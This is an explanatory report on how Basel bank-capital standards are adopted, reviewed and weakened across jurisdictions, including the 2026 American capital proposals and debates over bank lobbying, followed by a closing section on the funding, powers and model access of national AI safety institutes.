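Each country uses its own procedure to write Basel standards into law. The leverage ratio, which compares a bank's Tier 1 capital with its total exposures, is a good example to follow through that process because it is simple. The Basel Committee set the minimum at 3% in Basel III. In 2017 it added a buffer for the banks on the FSB's list, equal to half of each bank's capital surcharge.

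### From a Basel text to one bank's books

In the United States, regulators turned the 3% into law:

1. Three agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) drafted a rule, using powers that Congress had already given them.
2. They published the draft and took comments from banks and the public.
3. They adopted the 3% for the largest banks in 2013, and in 2014 they set a stricter 5% for the eight biggest.
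4. Each bank now reports its ratio every quarter. If one of the eight falls short of its full requirement, it faces automatic limits on dividends and bonuses.

In the EU, lawmakers did it:

1. The European Commission proposed a regulation in November 2016.
2. The European Parliament and the member governments amended it and passed it in 2019.
3. The 3% became compulsory in June 2021 and the buffer in January 2023. An EU regulation binds banks directly, so no national parliament had to act.
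4. The bank's supervisor can add something on top. BNP Paribas's 3.85% consists of the 3% minimum, half of its 1.5% surcharge and a supervisory add-on of 0.1%.

The American route is quicker, including for loosening rules. In late 2025 the agencies replaced the 5% requirement with 3% plus half of each bank's surcharge, without a vote in Congress. Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* (2026), a critique by finance and law professors, puts the new requirement at 3.9% on average from 1 April 2026. For a bank with exposures of $4 trillion, that cuts required capital from $200 billion to $156 billion, or by more than a fifth. Other members can hardly complain of a breach, because the new formula closely resembles the Basel one. An international minimum gives lax countries a standard to reach, but it also makes it more acceptable for strict countries to lower theirs.

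### What pushes countries to comply

Members of the Basel Committee promise in its Charter to implement the standards fully for their internationally active banks. The promise carries some weight because the officials who make it often write the domestic rules too. But it can't bind a parliament, and the officials change. Michael Barr, as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the work on an American draft of the final Basel III rules in 2023. His successor, Michelle Bowman, brought forward a much weaker one in 2026.

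Peer pressure works on officials who meet three or four times a year. Dombret and Wünsch, consultants at Oliver Wyman, describe the system of financial standards as resting largely on trust, since it has no enforcement mechanism like that of the WTO, which can allow a country that wins a case to retaliate with tariffs. A bank supervisor who neglects a Basel standard risks only embarrassment. The best evidence of how well embarrassment gets members to comply comes from the Basel Committee's assessments of them, which began in 2012.

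Access to large markets gives countries a more obvious reason to adopt the standards. Under a 1991 law, the United States considers whether a foreign bank's home authorities supervise its worldwide business. In May 2012 the Federal Reserve let the Chinese state bank ICBC buy control of an American bank, after deciding for the first time that a Chinese bank fully met this test. By then China had spent years adopting Basel rules, though it had its own reasons to want sounder banks. Similarly, the EU lets its banks treat a loan to a foreign bank as a loan to a bank, which usually carries a lower risk weight, only if it judges the foreign country's rules equivalent to its own. Even the United States faces some of this pressure. Barr (2026) acknowledged this in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* when he argued that adopting Basel III would reassure the foreign regulators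 of American banks. But the EU judged the American rules equivalent in 2014, and withdrawing that judgement would hurt European banks too.

The IMF and the World Bank have assessed countries' financial systems since 1999, partly against the Basel Committee's core principles for supervision. Countries that need a loan have the most reason to listen. South Korea's agreement with the IMF in December 1997, before the assessments began, included a timetable for its banks to meet the Basel capital standard. The United States, which does not borrow from the IMF, had its first full assessment only in 2010, after its own financial crisis. For a country that isn't borrowing, a bad assessment mainly helps domestic officials who already want stronger powers.

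Investors and rating agencies put direct pressure on banks, since a bank that looks weak pays more to borrow. Christie, a fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, points out in *Basel Under Siege* that most banks on both sides of the Atlantic keep more capital than regulators require, which is decent evidence that something besides the rule matters. But shareholders also like dividends and share buybacks, so they can push banks to hold less capital when regulators ease requirements. The largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026, which Money and Banking attributes to the coming cuts in requirements.

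Twice a year, the Committee publishes a scorecard of which members have adopted which standards, and it also reports to the G20. These reports made it clear in advance who would miss the January 2023 deadline for the last parts of Basel III, but most members missed it anyway. The scorecards also don't show whether a member's rule follows the standard or weakens it, so the Committee needed some way to judge the content of the rules.

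### The assessments that began in 2012

In January 2012 the governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee endorsed its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. One part tracks whether members adopt the standards on time. The other is a peer review of whether their rules match the Basel text. A review goes roughly as follows:

1. The member answers a detailed questionnaire that links its own rules to each Basel requirement.
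2. A team of officials from other members compares the two texts, lists the differences and visits the country to talk to regulators and banks.
3. Where it can, the team uses data from the country's large banks to estimate how much each difference changes their capital ratios.
4. The member may correct its rules up to a cut-off date, and the corrections count.
5. The team proposes a grade for each part of the rules and an overall grade. The Committee approves the report and publishes it with the member's reply.

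| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The rules meet all the minimum provisions, with no material differences |
| Largely compliant | They miss only minor provisions, with limited effects on stability or fair competition |
| Materially non-compliant | They miss key provisions, or the differences could have a material effect |
| Non-compliant | The member has not adopted the rules, or the differences could have a severe effect |

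Reviewers note where a member's rules go beyond Basel, but stricter rules in one area don't make up for shortfalls in another or improve a poor mark. They judge only the written rules, not how well the member enforces them.

The Committee reviewed the capital rules of all its members between 2012 and 2016. Japan, China, Canada and Switzerland were among the many that got the top grade. The United States got "largely compliant" in December 2014. Its rules on *securitisation*, in which banks package loans and sell them to investors, got a poor mark, partly because Congress had forbidden regulators to rely on credit ratings, which the Basel text used.

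The EU received a rating of "materially non-compliant" in the same month, and Christie notes that it was the only major jurisdiction to fail. Its worst mark was for derivatives. Basel III makes banks hold capital against *credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk*, the danger that a derivative loses value because the other side becomes less creditworthy. The EU had exempted derivatives with most non-financial companies, pension funds and governments from this requirement. It also let banks hold about a quarter less capital against loans to small businesses.

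Jurisdictions made most of the visible changes before they were graded. The Committee says many brought their rules closer to the standard while the reviews were under way, and China and Brazil both made corrections in 2013 before they received the top grade. A regulator can fix a definition or add a missing paragraph in a few weeks, and colleagues agree more readily when a foreign team is about to publish. The EU's failing grade led to much less change. Its 2024 banking law kept both the derivatives exemption and the discount for small businesses. Parliamentarians and governments had chosen those departures deliberately and could defend them to voters, few of whom had heard of the grade.

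The exemption may even have become easier to copy. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) summarises American proposals of March 2026 that would also exempt "client-facing" derivatives from the CVA charge. The two exemptions may not cover the same trades, but an American official can now answer European criticism on this point fairly easily.

### Whether the rules made banks safer

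A working party of the Basel Committee reported in 1999 that the average capital ratio at large G10 banks rose from 9.3% in 1988, the year of the Accord, to 11.2% in 1996. It was less certain that the Accord caused the rise, because investors were also demanding more capital after the debt crisis and banks might have raised some of it anyway. The average was already above the Accord's 8% minimum in 1988, so the typical bank was not raising its ratio just to reach the minimum.

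The Accord was less well suited to preventing the kinds of failures that had led people to want regulation. Kobrak and Troege (2015) argue in *From Basel to bailouts* that its capital rules would not have prevented the bank failures of the 1970s and 1980s. Herstatt had assets of about DM 2.35 billion, so even with a 100% weight on every asset, the Accord would have required DM 188 million of capital. The bank's losses were DM 470 million when it closed. Those losses came from currency positions, and the Committee did not require capital against these until the end of 1997. At Banco Ambrosiano, no supervisor was looking at the Luxembourg company, and BCCI's problem was fraud.

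Kobrak and Troege go further and suggest that the Accord's real purpose was to placate political constituencies and the banks. The mismatch alone doesn't establish this. The Accord's promoters were worried mainly about losses on loans to Latin America, and a capital cushion is a sensible protection against bad loans. But the finding is a reason to be wary of reading the Accord as a cure for Herstatt.

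Banks also adapted to the rules. Under the Accord, a promise to lend for just under a year needed no capital. In the years before 2007, banks used such promises to back off-balance-sheet vehicles that bought mortgage securities with short-term borrowing. When investors stopped lending to these vehicles in 2007, the banks had to support them. Basel II, published in 2004, was supposed to measure risk better and allowed large banks to use their own models. Dombret and Wünsch say this shrank the capital of international banks, contrary to its aim, though they give no figures.

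Some of the strongest criticism comes from the Basel Committee itself, which says that banks entered the 2007–09 crisis with too much borrowing and too little ready cash, and that at its height many people stopped believing the risk-weighted ratios that banks reported. In 2013 the Committee found that differences in how banks measured the same risks could move a bank's reported ratio by as much as two percentage points either way from 10%, so two banks with identical loans could report 8% and 12%.

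Basel III raised banks' capital considerably. Money and Banking reports that the largest American banks' ratio of common equity (shareholders' money, the strictest kind of capital) to risk-weighted assets rose from low single digits to about 13%. Their leverage ratios peaked at 7% in 2016 and then fell to about 6%, as their assets grew faster than their capital. High ratios have not always prevented failure, though. Credit Suisse reported a common equity ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022 and needed a rescue within three months. Better-capitalised banks are probably safer, because they can lose more before their lenders do, but banks have repeatedly got into trouble in ways the rules did not cover.

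### The final Basel III rules in late 2026

The Committee completed Basel III in 2017. Its governors first wanted the last parts to take effect in January 2022, but postponed them by a year during the pandemic. The table shows the position at the start of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Main rules start | Rules on trading risk start | Delay after January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | End of March 2024, for its international banks | The same date | 15 months |
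| EU | January 2025 | January 2027, after two postponements | 2 years, or 4 for trading |
| UK | January 2027 | January 2027, except the use of banks' own models, a year later | 4 years, or 5 for models |
| US | No final rule yet; perhaps mid-2027 | The same | About 4.5 years |

The American rules have changed in substance as well as timing. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that the 2023 draft would have raised the capital requirement by as much as 20%, while the March 2026 version would cut requirements for the big Wall Street banks by about 5%. The banks had lobbied hard against the earlier draft. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) notes that the 2023 draft would have applied the whole package to banks with assets of $100 billion or more, whereas the 2026 version generally does so only from $700 billion. The higher threshold does not in itself breach the Basel standards, which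 are meant for internationally active banks.

Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote before the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). Under the proposal, the rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption (Fox Rothschild, 2026), which is why the table gives mid-2027. Banks are still asking for changes, including to the treatment of credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. These lines currently need no capital. The proposal would count 10% of them, because regulators doubt that banks would cancel them in a crisis. Short promises to lend raised much the same worry in 2007.

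Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, voted against the proposals and counted more than 20 places where they fell materially below Basel III. He objected especially to how they treated the *output floor*, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement. Suppose a firm that only trades has risk-weighted assets of $1,000 million under the regulators' standard method and $600 million under its own models. Basel III's floor is 72.5% of the standard figure once fully phased in, so the firm must use $725 million and, at 8%, hold $58 million of capital. The American proposal has no such floor, so the firm could use $600 million and hold $48 million. The proposal also makes the standard figure a ceiling. If the firm's models showed $1,200 million, it could use $1,000 million and hold $80 million of capital instead of $96 million.

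The agencies have a reasonable reply to part of this. Their proposal would stop the largest banks from using their own models for any ordinary loans, whereas Basel III still permits this for many, so the floor would matter only for trading. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) says that capital would remain substantially higher than before the financial crisis. Money and Banking's forecast is consistent with this, since it expects the common equity ratio across the system to fall from 13.4% to about 12.9%. But the Committee's reviewers don't let strict rules make up for weak ones, so a country whose banks have plenty of capital overall can still fail on trading risk.

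### Slippage or breakdown

The United States has adopted Basel standards late before. The Committee published Basel II in June 2004, but the American agencies did not issue their final rule, which covered a small group of the largest banks, until December 2007. The financial crisis hit before any of those banks had fully switched over. The international system survived the delay, and the members agreed Basel III within three years. The trading rules are also complicated. Christie traces them to proposals of 2013 and thinks calibrating them properly matters more than keeping to a strict timetable.

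The present delay differs in that the EU and the UK have postponed their trading rules while watching what the United States does, because their banks compete with American ones in trading. In 2025, Christie thought Europe might pause its own upgrades if the Americans did nothing, and observed that bankers on each side cite the other when asking for lower requirements. Barr fears a "race to the bottom", in which other countries drop the output floor because the United States has. So far the EU, the UK and Japan have all kept a floor in their rules, though with long transition periods.

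Christie doubts that the United States will leave the Committee, because an American government that dislikes a standard can change it at home. Continued membership is therefore weak evidence that a country will follow the standards, since a member that has lost interest can keep attending meetings and still write whatever rules it likes.

On the evidence so far, the delays have been fairly ordinary, but the content has weakened more seriously than it did with Basel II, because the United States, the largest market, proposes to drop parts of the standard permanently instead of adopting them late. This is not yet a breakdown, since Japan and several other members went ahead without waiting, the EU has most of the package in force, and the American agencies still present their rules as an implementation of Basel III. This assessment should change if the EU and the UK let January 2027 pass without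 applying their trading rules, if other members start removing the floor, or if the Committee is unwilling to publish a low grade for the United States.

### Adoption on paper and enforcement

A country can copy a standard word for word and then not enforce it. Outsiders can check adoption from published documents. These are the main signs:

- The authorities have published a final text with a starting date. The United States has produced two proposals since 2023, and neither has bound a bank.
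- The rule covers the banks that the standard was written for, including any that would be dangerous if they failed.
- Reviewers from other countries have compared the text with the standard, or the authorities have explained the differences themselves.
- Temporary relief has an end date, and the authorities have kept to earlier ones.

Enforcement is harder to see because supervisors keep most of their findings confidential. An outsider can still look for these signs:

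- Supervisors sometimes reject a bank's model or make it recalculate its risk weights, and the bank's reported ratio drops as a result.
- Banks that fall short have to raise capital, shrink or stop paying dividends, and some identifiable bank has actually done so.
- The authority has enough experienced examiners. Barr says that the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%.
- Examiners can still act on a problem early. In the last weeks of 2026 the American agencies revised both the system they use to rate banks and the standards for formal findings that a bank must fix, as Hill (2026), in *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks*, and Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*, report. The effect will depend on what examiners stop raising.
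- When a bank fails, its losses bear some relation to the capital it had been reporting.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, did badly on the last of these. It reported strong capital ratios even as rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, because American rules let it value bonds at their original cost if it said it would hold them to maturity. Its supervisors had found weaknesses in its risk management but did not make it fix them in time. The United States also did not apply some of the Basel III liquidity rules to the bank because it was too small, so both adoption and enforcement had gaps. The 2026 proposals would make banks with assets between $100 billion and $700 billion count gains and losses on some of their bonds in their capital, phased in over five years, but according to Money and Banking they would keep the exception for bonds held to maturity.

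## Who has a seat, and how much influence the banks have

The pressures that lead countries to adopt Basel standards also act on countries that had no part in writing them. Until 2009 that meant nearly every country. The Basel Committee began with twelve member countries and added Spain on 1 February 2001, as Sato (2024) notes in *Overview of the History of Banking Supervision*. The political scientist Roman Goldbach lists thirteen countries that joined in 2009: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. Hong Kong and the European Union complete the present 28 jurisdictions, which send 45 institutions. (Goldbach counts Hong Kong as an older member, but it isn't on Sato's list.)

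Critics say the Committee shut out most of the countries it wrote rules for and listened too closely to the banks it was supposed to regulate. Most of the evidence on both points comes from the making of Basel II, between 1999 and 2004.

### How outsiders took part before 2009

The Committee let outsiders contribute without giving them a vote. Supervisors from outside the G10 helped to draft its 1996 report on cross-border banking, which supervisors from 140 countries then endorsed. They contributed more to the *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* of September 1997. The year before, the G7 finance ministers had asked for effective supervision in every important financial market, including emerging ones, and the Committee responded with 25 principles on what a country's supervisory system needs. There are now 29, on topics such as supervisors' powers, early intervention and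 what supervisors should expect of banks.

Outsiders could help with the Core Principles fairly easily because a principle about early intervention does not take business away from any country's banks, whereas capital rules do. For Basel II, the Basel Committee consulted more widely than it had in 1988, but its members still made the decisions. Senior supervisors from 16 countries outside the G10 met the Committee in an International Liaison Group, and regional groups of supervisors could take part in its subcommittees. An official told Blom that the aim was to bring in other views "without overburdening the efficiency of its work processes". The Committee also held seminars and consultations with regulators from over 100 countries, according to Alexander.

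*From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) quotes objections that central banks outside the Committee made in 2001. The Reserve Bank of India expected a "significant increase" in capital charges for banks in developing countries, which would not qualify to use their own risk models. The People's Bank of China thought the proposals "basically address the needs of large and complex banks in G-10 countries". Five large developing countries raised the problem again at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, and the Committee's chairman, William McDonough of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

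Germany was more successful with a late objection. In the autumn of 2001, during an election campaign, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder threatened to veto any European law based on Basel II if it made borrowing more expensive for small and medium-sized German companies. Japan and other continental European members supported Germany, and in July 2002 the Committee changed the treatment of such companies. Both complaints were about the cost of the new rules to particular countries, and the one from inside the Committee, backed by a credible veto threat, changed the text. This is better evidence that seats mattered than any general argument about legitimacy.

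### The effect on borrowing costs

Basel II replaced the flat requirement of 8 in capital for every 100 lent to a company with one that depended on the borrower's chance of default. The table shows the capital required for a loan of 100 to a large company under the 2004 formula for banks that use their own ratings. The figures assume that the loan has two and a half years left and that the bank would lose 45% of it in a default.

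| Chance of default within a year | Capital, 1988 | Capital, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 8 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 8 | 12.0 |

Suppose shareholders expect a return 10 percentage points higher than the interest the bank pays its lenders. The extra 4 of capital on the riskiest loan then costs the bank 0.4 a year, so it would have to charge the company about 0.4 percentage points more. The safest company could pay almost 0.6 points less. Most borrowers with low ratings were in developing countries, so governments, banks and companies there had reason to worry.

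*Basel II and Developing Countries*, an empirical study of this concern, treats the effect as dependent on how much capital requirements influence the price and supply of loans. Banks already charged risky borrowers more and often held more capital than the minimum. Claessens, Underhill and Zhang went further in *The Political Economy of Global Financial Governance*, arguing that Basel II served powerful market players and could make both domestic and foreign finance more expensive for developing countries.

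The Committee could reasonably answer that the reform was meant to require more capital for riskier loans. A better objection is that loans spread across rich and poor countries are less likely to go bad together, so a bank with both may need less capital than the formula requires by setting capital loan by loan. Nobody can say how large the effect on borrowers would have been, because the financial crisis interrupted Basel II before most countries had fully applied it.

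### What enlargement changed

The new members joined in 2009, in time for Basel III, but it is hard to find a provision that they clearly changed. The Committee kept the risk weights and the use of banks' own models, which India, China and South Africa had complained about in 2001. The change in adoption is easier to see, as China and Brazil corrected their rules to earn the top grade in the Committee's peer reviews. The new members may also have influenced drafts in ways outsiders can't see, because the Committee publishes no minutes.

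Enlargement also left the original complaint unresolved for smaller countries. India now has a seat, but most of the jurisdictions that apply Basel rules still do not. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, asks why countries with small banks that have never operated abroad adopt standards designed for banks with trillions of dollars in assets.

### How the banks' own models got into Basel II

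Banks had already won the right to use their own models for market risk. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard charge, and the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for large international banks, objected that it ignored the most advanced methods. In April 1995 the Committee accepted models that estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading in a given period, even though different banks' models had given widely different results for the same trades in a test. Lall stresses that in March 1995 the Committee's chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, and the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, met socially and agreed to start confidential talks. But the document published in April was probably mostly written by then, so the meeting is better evidence of how close the two sides were than of why the Committee accepted the models.

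The IIF began pressing for a similar change in the rules for loans in November 1997. Supervisors were doubtful. In February 1998 the Committee's chairman, the Dutch central banker Tom de Swaan, spoke of "formidable obstacles", and that September economists from the Bank of England reported that banks' internal ratings were not transparent enough. But McDonough had become chairman in June, and the New York Fed was one of the main supporters of models. At its first meeting under him, in July, the Committee decided to renegotiate the Accord.

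The Committee's first consultation paper, of June 1999, relied mainly on ratings from outside agencies and gave a few paragraphs to the idea that some sophisticated banks might use their own. The IIF campaigned publicly and privately for wider use of banks' own ratings, and on Lall's account every member of the Committee supported the idea by the middle of 2000. The second paper, of January 2001, set out two detailed versions of the internal approach. The Swiss supervisors apparently didn't believe in using models for regulation at all, but according to Blom they argued for more capital and did not contest the models. The negotiators continued even after Jón Daníelsson of the London School of Economics warned the Committee that May that models break down in a crisis, when the relationships they assume stop holding.

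The table sets the main disputes beside their outcomes, using Lall's and Blom's accounts.

| Issue | Early proposal | Objection | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of borrowers | Mainly from outside agencies | Large banks wanted to use their own | Large banks may use their own |
| Credit derivatives | An extra charge | The derivatives industry called it unjustified | Dropped in 2001 |
| Top-rated securitised loans | 20% risk weight | The securitisation industry and the IIF called it too strict | 7% for banks using the advanced approach, 20% under the standard one |
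| Operational risk (fraud, errors, disasters) | A new charge | Banks wanted none | Kept, but low and easy to avoid |
| Companies without a rating | 100% weight | Germany feared dearer loans to small firms | A lower weight than for badly rated companies |
| Credit card debt | A heavy charge | American supervisors feared for their banks | Capital only against unexpected losses |

Lowering the risk weight from 20% to 7% cut the capital a large bank needed for $1 billion of top-rated securitised loans from $16 million to $5.6 million. Securitised loans later produced some of the largest losses of the 2007–09 crisis.

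The Committee also retreated from the promise in its 1999 paper that the new rules should "at least maintain the current overall level of capital". The 2001 paper kept that aim only for banks on the standard approach. A study that year suggested that the large banks' requirements would rise by 5% even under the advanced internal approach, so the Committee and the banks went back to adjusting the formulas. A 2006 study estimated that requirements would fall by up to 26.7% under the advanced approach and rise by 1.7% under the standard approach. Some of the fall may reflect the study's timing, because formulas based on default risk require less capital in a boom.

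### Evidence that the banks captured the Committee

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry shapes its own regulation at the expense of everyone else. Lall looks for it by comparing the Committee's first proposals with what the lobbies asked for and with the final text, and by interviewing people who were there. He attributes the pattern to timing. Early decisions are hard to reverse, so the groups that learn of the agenda first have the most influence, as long as no parliament can undo the deal later. An American association of smaller banks told him that by the time it got involved, the modelling approach was "already set in stone".

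This account fits the internal ratings well, but it doesn't easily explain how Schröder still got his change when he intervened after the second paper, though Lall considers the changes after 2001 minor. It is also hard to tell how far banks persuaded supervisors and how far supervisors already agreed with them. Supervisors had their own reason to want risk-sensitive rules, since banks were exploiting the crude weights of 1988 by selling safe loans and keeping risky ones.

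Griffith-Jones and Persaud offered an answer to this in *The Political Economy of Basle II* (2003), arguing that bankers' superior expertise leads regulators to adopt the bankers' view sincerely, which they called "a capture of minds". An outsider can detect it by comparing what the rules address with where markets actually fail. The low charge for securitised loans looks like such a mismatch. But the test can't distinguish capture from an honest mistake by both sides, and it is much easier to apply after a crisis.

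*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) compares the positions that supervisors from a few large countries took on 30 issues in Basel II and III with what banks wrote in public consultations. Most of the supervisors' positions come from leaks reported by the trade journal Risk.net. A supervisor was 30% more likely to oppose a rule if the country's largest banks opposed it. The views of smaller banks had no effect, even where their combined market share was larger. The link with large banks' views was strongest for officials who had worked at large banks. Negotiators diluted, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals, and did so more often when a rule would hit some countries' large banks harder than others'.

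One of their examples is Andreas Dombret of the Bundesbank, who in October 2015 called a floor under banks' modelled requirements "a reasonable approach" and a year later opposed it on Germany's behalf. This evidence is broader than Lall's, but it depends on press leaks, and the sample leaves out every country that joined in 2009. A supervisor and a large bank might also agree because both think a rule would harm the national economy. The finding about smaller banks counts against that explanation, but Haselmann and colleagues accept that they can't rule it out.

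### Evidence that lobbying often failed

Young (2010), in *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, studied campaigns over Basel II by international lobbies and by groups in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. He traced individual decisions, ran regressions, and compared campaigns to find which combinations of conditions went with success. No single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed, and conflict among firms strongly affected the result. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, used archives and interviews and found that access to the Committee did not always bring influence, and that influence sometimes made a rule stricter.

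Goldbach coded documents from the negotiations and counted how many proposals from each of nine kinds of actor ended up in the agreement. International banks succeeded with 17 of their 43 proposals (40%), American regulators with 18 of 36 (50%), and the Committee itself with 28 of 45 (62%). Commain (2022), using newer data on Basel III, also finds that lobbying succeeds only when circumstances favour it.

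A count like Goldbach's gives a technical detail the same weight as the decision to let banks rate their own borrowers, which was worth more to the largest banks than most of the other items together. So the banks could lose most of their requests and still get what they cared about most. Young's finding about conflict helps explain why. Large banks were united on internal ratings, and the small banks that stood to lose from them got involved late. Large banks were also united on operational risk, but supervisors cared about it after a rogue trader destroyed Barings, a British bank, so the banks could only weaken the charge, not avoid it.

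The case that banks captured the Committee is weaker for Basel III. Writing soon after its publication, Lall called it a failure too, noting that the Committee had delayed the leverage ratio and seemed ready to leave the surcharge on the largest banks to supervisors' discretion. Both measures have since become binding in many jurisdictions. He was right that lobbying softened the package, since the Committee relaxed its liquidity rules much as the IIF had asked. But in 2010 the IIF warned that raising capital ratios by two percentage points would cut output in the euro area, Japan and the United States by 3.1% by 2015, while the regulators' own study put the loss at 0.38% over five years. Regulators raised the core minimum despite the warning, though by less than many economists wanted.

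### Whether consultation makes the Committee accountable

Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, defend the Committee against the charge that it is a secretive club. They acknowledge that it has many of the features critics dislike, but find a structure in the way it works that could be a model for more accountable international law-making. A reviewer for Opinio Juris, in *EJIL on global administrative law* (2006), took their paper to show that even central bankers were adopting familiar administrative procedures, such as publishing drafts. Michael Barr, who was a law professor at the time, later voted against the American capital proposals of 2026 as a Federal Reserve governor.

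The record of Basel II partly supports them. The Committee held three rounds of consultation, and anyone could respond without going through a national regulator. It published the replies to the second and third papers online, so scholars could later compare what the lobbies had asked for with what they got. National authorities also had to consult at home. The US Congress objected to the expected fall in bank capital and threatened to block Basel II, and American regulators planned to apply it only to about 20 large banks. Lall's claim that no legislature could effectively check the Committee is therefore too strong, at least for the United States.

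Blom counted who replied, and the results are less encouraging:

| Source of replies | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Private financial firms and their associations | 70% | 66% |
| Supervisory authorities | 18% | 20% |
| Other private firms and associations | 3% | 4% |
| Others | 10% | 10% |
| Number of replies | 257 | 186 |

The supervisors who replied came mainly from countries without a seat, and about 30% of them wrote explicitly with or for their own banks. The other respondents included a community group from the Bronx that warned in 2003 about subprime mortgages, the risky home loans at the centre of the later crisis. Anyone could comment, but doing so took time, specialist knowledge and a strong interest, and banks had all three. The large banks had also helped to shape the 2001 draft before the small banks saw it. The Committee could not simply have excluded the large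 banks, because it needed their data to calibrate its formulas.

### Agreement, consent and safeguards

Each member of a club that decides by consensus can block a proposal. If every member had an independent 5% chance of blocking one, a club of 13 would pass it 51% of the time and a club of 28 would pass it 24% of the time. Real members trade concessions, so this calculation overstates the difficulty. The Committee's history doesn't show that larger groups are slower. Thirteen countries took nearly six years to replace the 1988 Accord, while twice as many agreed on the first Basel III package much faster, under pressure from G20 leaders.

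A small group still finds it easier to settle technical details, but outsiders have more reason to resent its rules. Neither IOSCO's votes for all ordinary members nor the FSB's regional groups for non-members give a small country much control over the wording. Some safeguards against exclusion and capture are available to a club of any size:

- Publish the question before working on the answer. Small banks and developing countries needed to comment in 1998 or 1999, while the Committee was still deciding whether to use internal ratings at all.
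- Bring some non-members into the drafting groups from the start, and pay their costs if necessary. A liaison group that reacts to drafts can usually change only details.
- Publish a list of meetings with outside interests, and minutes that at least record who attended. This costs some candour, and members may simply move their frank conversations elsewhere.
- Ask for comments from those who won't write unprompted, such as borrowers and academics, and publish reasons for rejecting the main objections.
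- Set a measurable aim at the outset and have someone independent test the draft against it. When the Committee dropped its aim of maintaining capital for all banks, it should have had to explain why.
- Limit how soon officials can move between the club and the firms it writes rules for. A strict limit would also keep out people who understand the business, so a waiting period is probably better than a ban.
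- Write a simpler version for countries whose firms don't need the full rules, with their supervisors doing the drafting.

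## What the network of AI safety institutes has built since 2023

Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI systems. It started as a taskforce in the spring of 2023 and became an institute after the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted that November. The United States founded its own in February 2024. By November 2024, nine countries and the European Union had either created an institute or given the job to an existing office, and they had formed a network.

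The table covers all ten members. Most of the funding figures come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the Brussels think tank CFG. The figures cover different periods, so they allow only a rough comparison. Those for Australia and Korea are for research on AI-generated content only. The last column shows how often each institute ran the AI models itself in the network's three joint tests. It is based on *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which examined the reports on those tests.

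| Member | Body | Known funding | Joint tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Over £100 million at the start, with yearly funding promised until 2030 | 3 |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | S$50 million in 2022, for the research centre it grew out of | 3 |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | A$2.2 million a year | 2 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million for 2024/25 | 1 |
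| EU | AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | 1 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Unclear | 1 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Unclear | 1 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | $1.8 million a year for four years | 1 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | 0 |
| Kenya | AI Safety Institute | Unclear | 0 |

Neither survey includes staff numbers. Adan and colleagues find that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they find no public record of dedicated computing power.

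### What the institutes can make companies do

The EU's AI Office is the only member of the network with regulatory powers. It enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act for the European Commission, which can demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots), test the models and impose fines. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for valid and reproducible tests. CFG doubted in 2024 that one office could both enforce the law and do an institute's research. The Office still had no head of AI safety more than 104 days after its launch, whereas the American institute had found one within 74 days.

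The other institutes mostly depend on companies' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding that gave the American institute access to their models before and after release, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some companies told CFG that they worked with that institute because it did the best work.

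Britain briefly lost this access in the autumn of 2026. The Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters (Rozen, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that testing could go ahead. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

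The British institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests such models, but it lost access because of a foreign government's request to two companies and regained it through a minister's lobbying.

### New names in London and Washington

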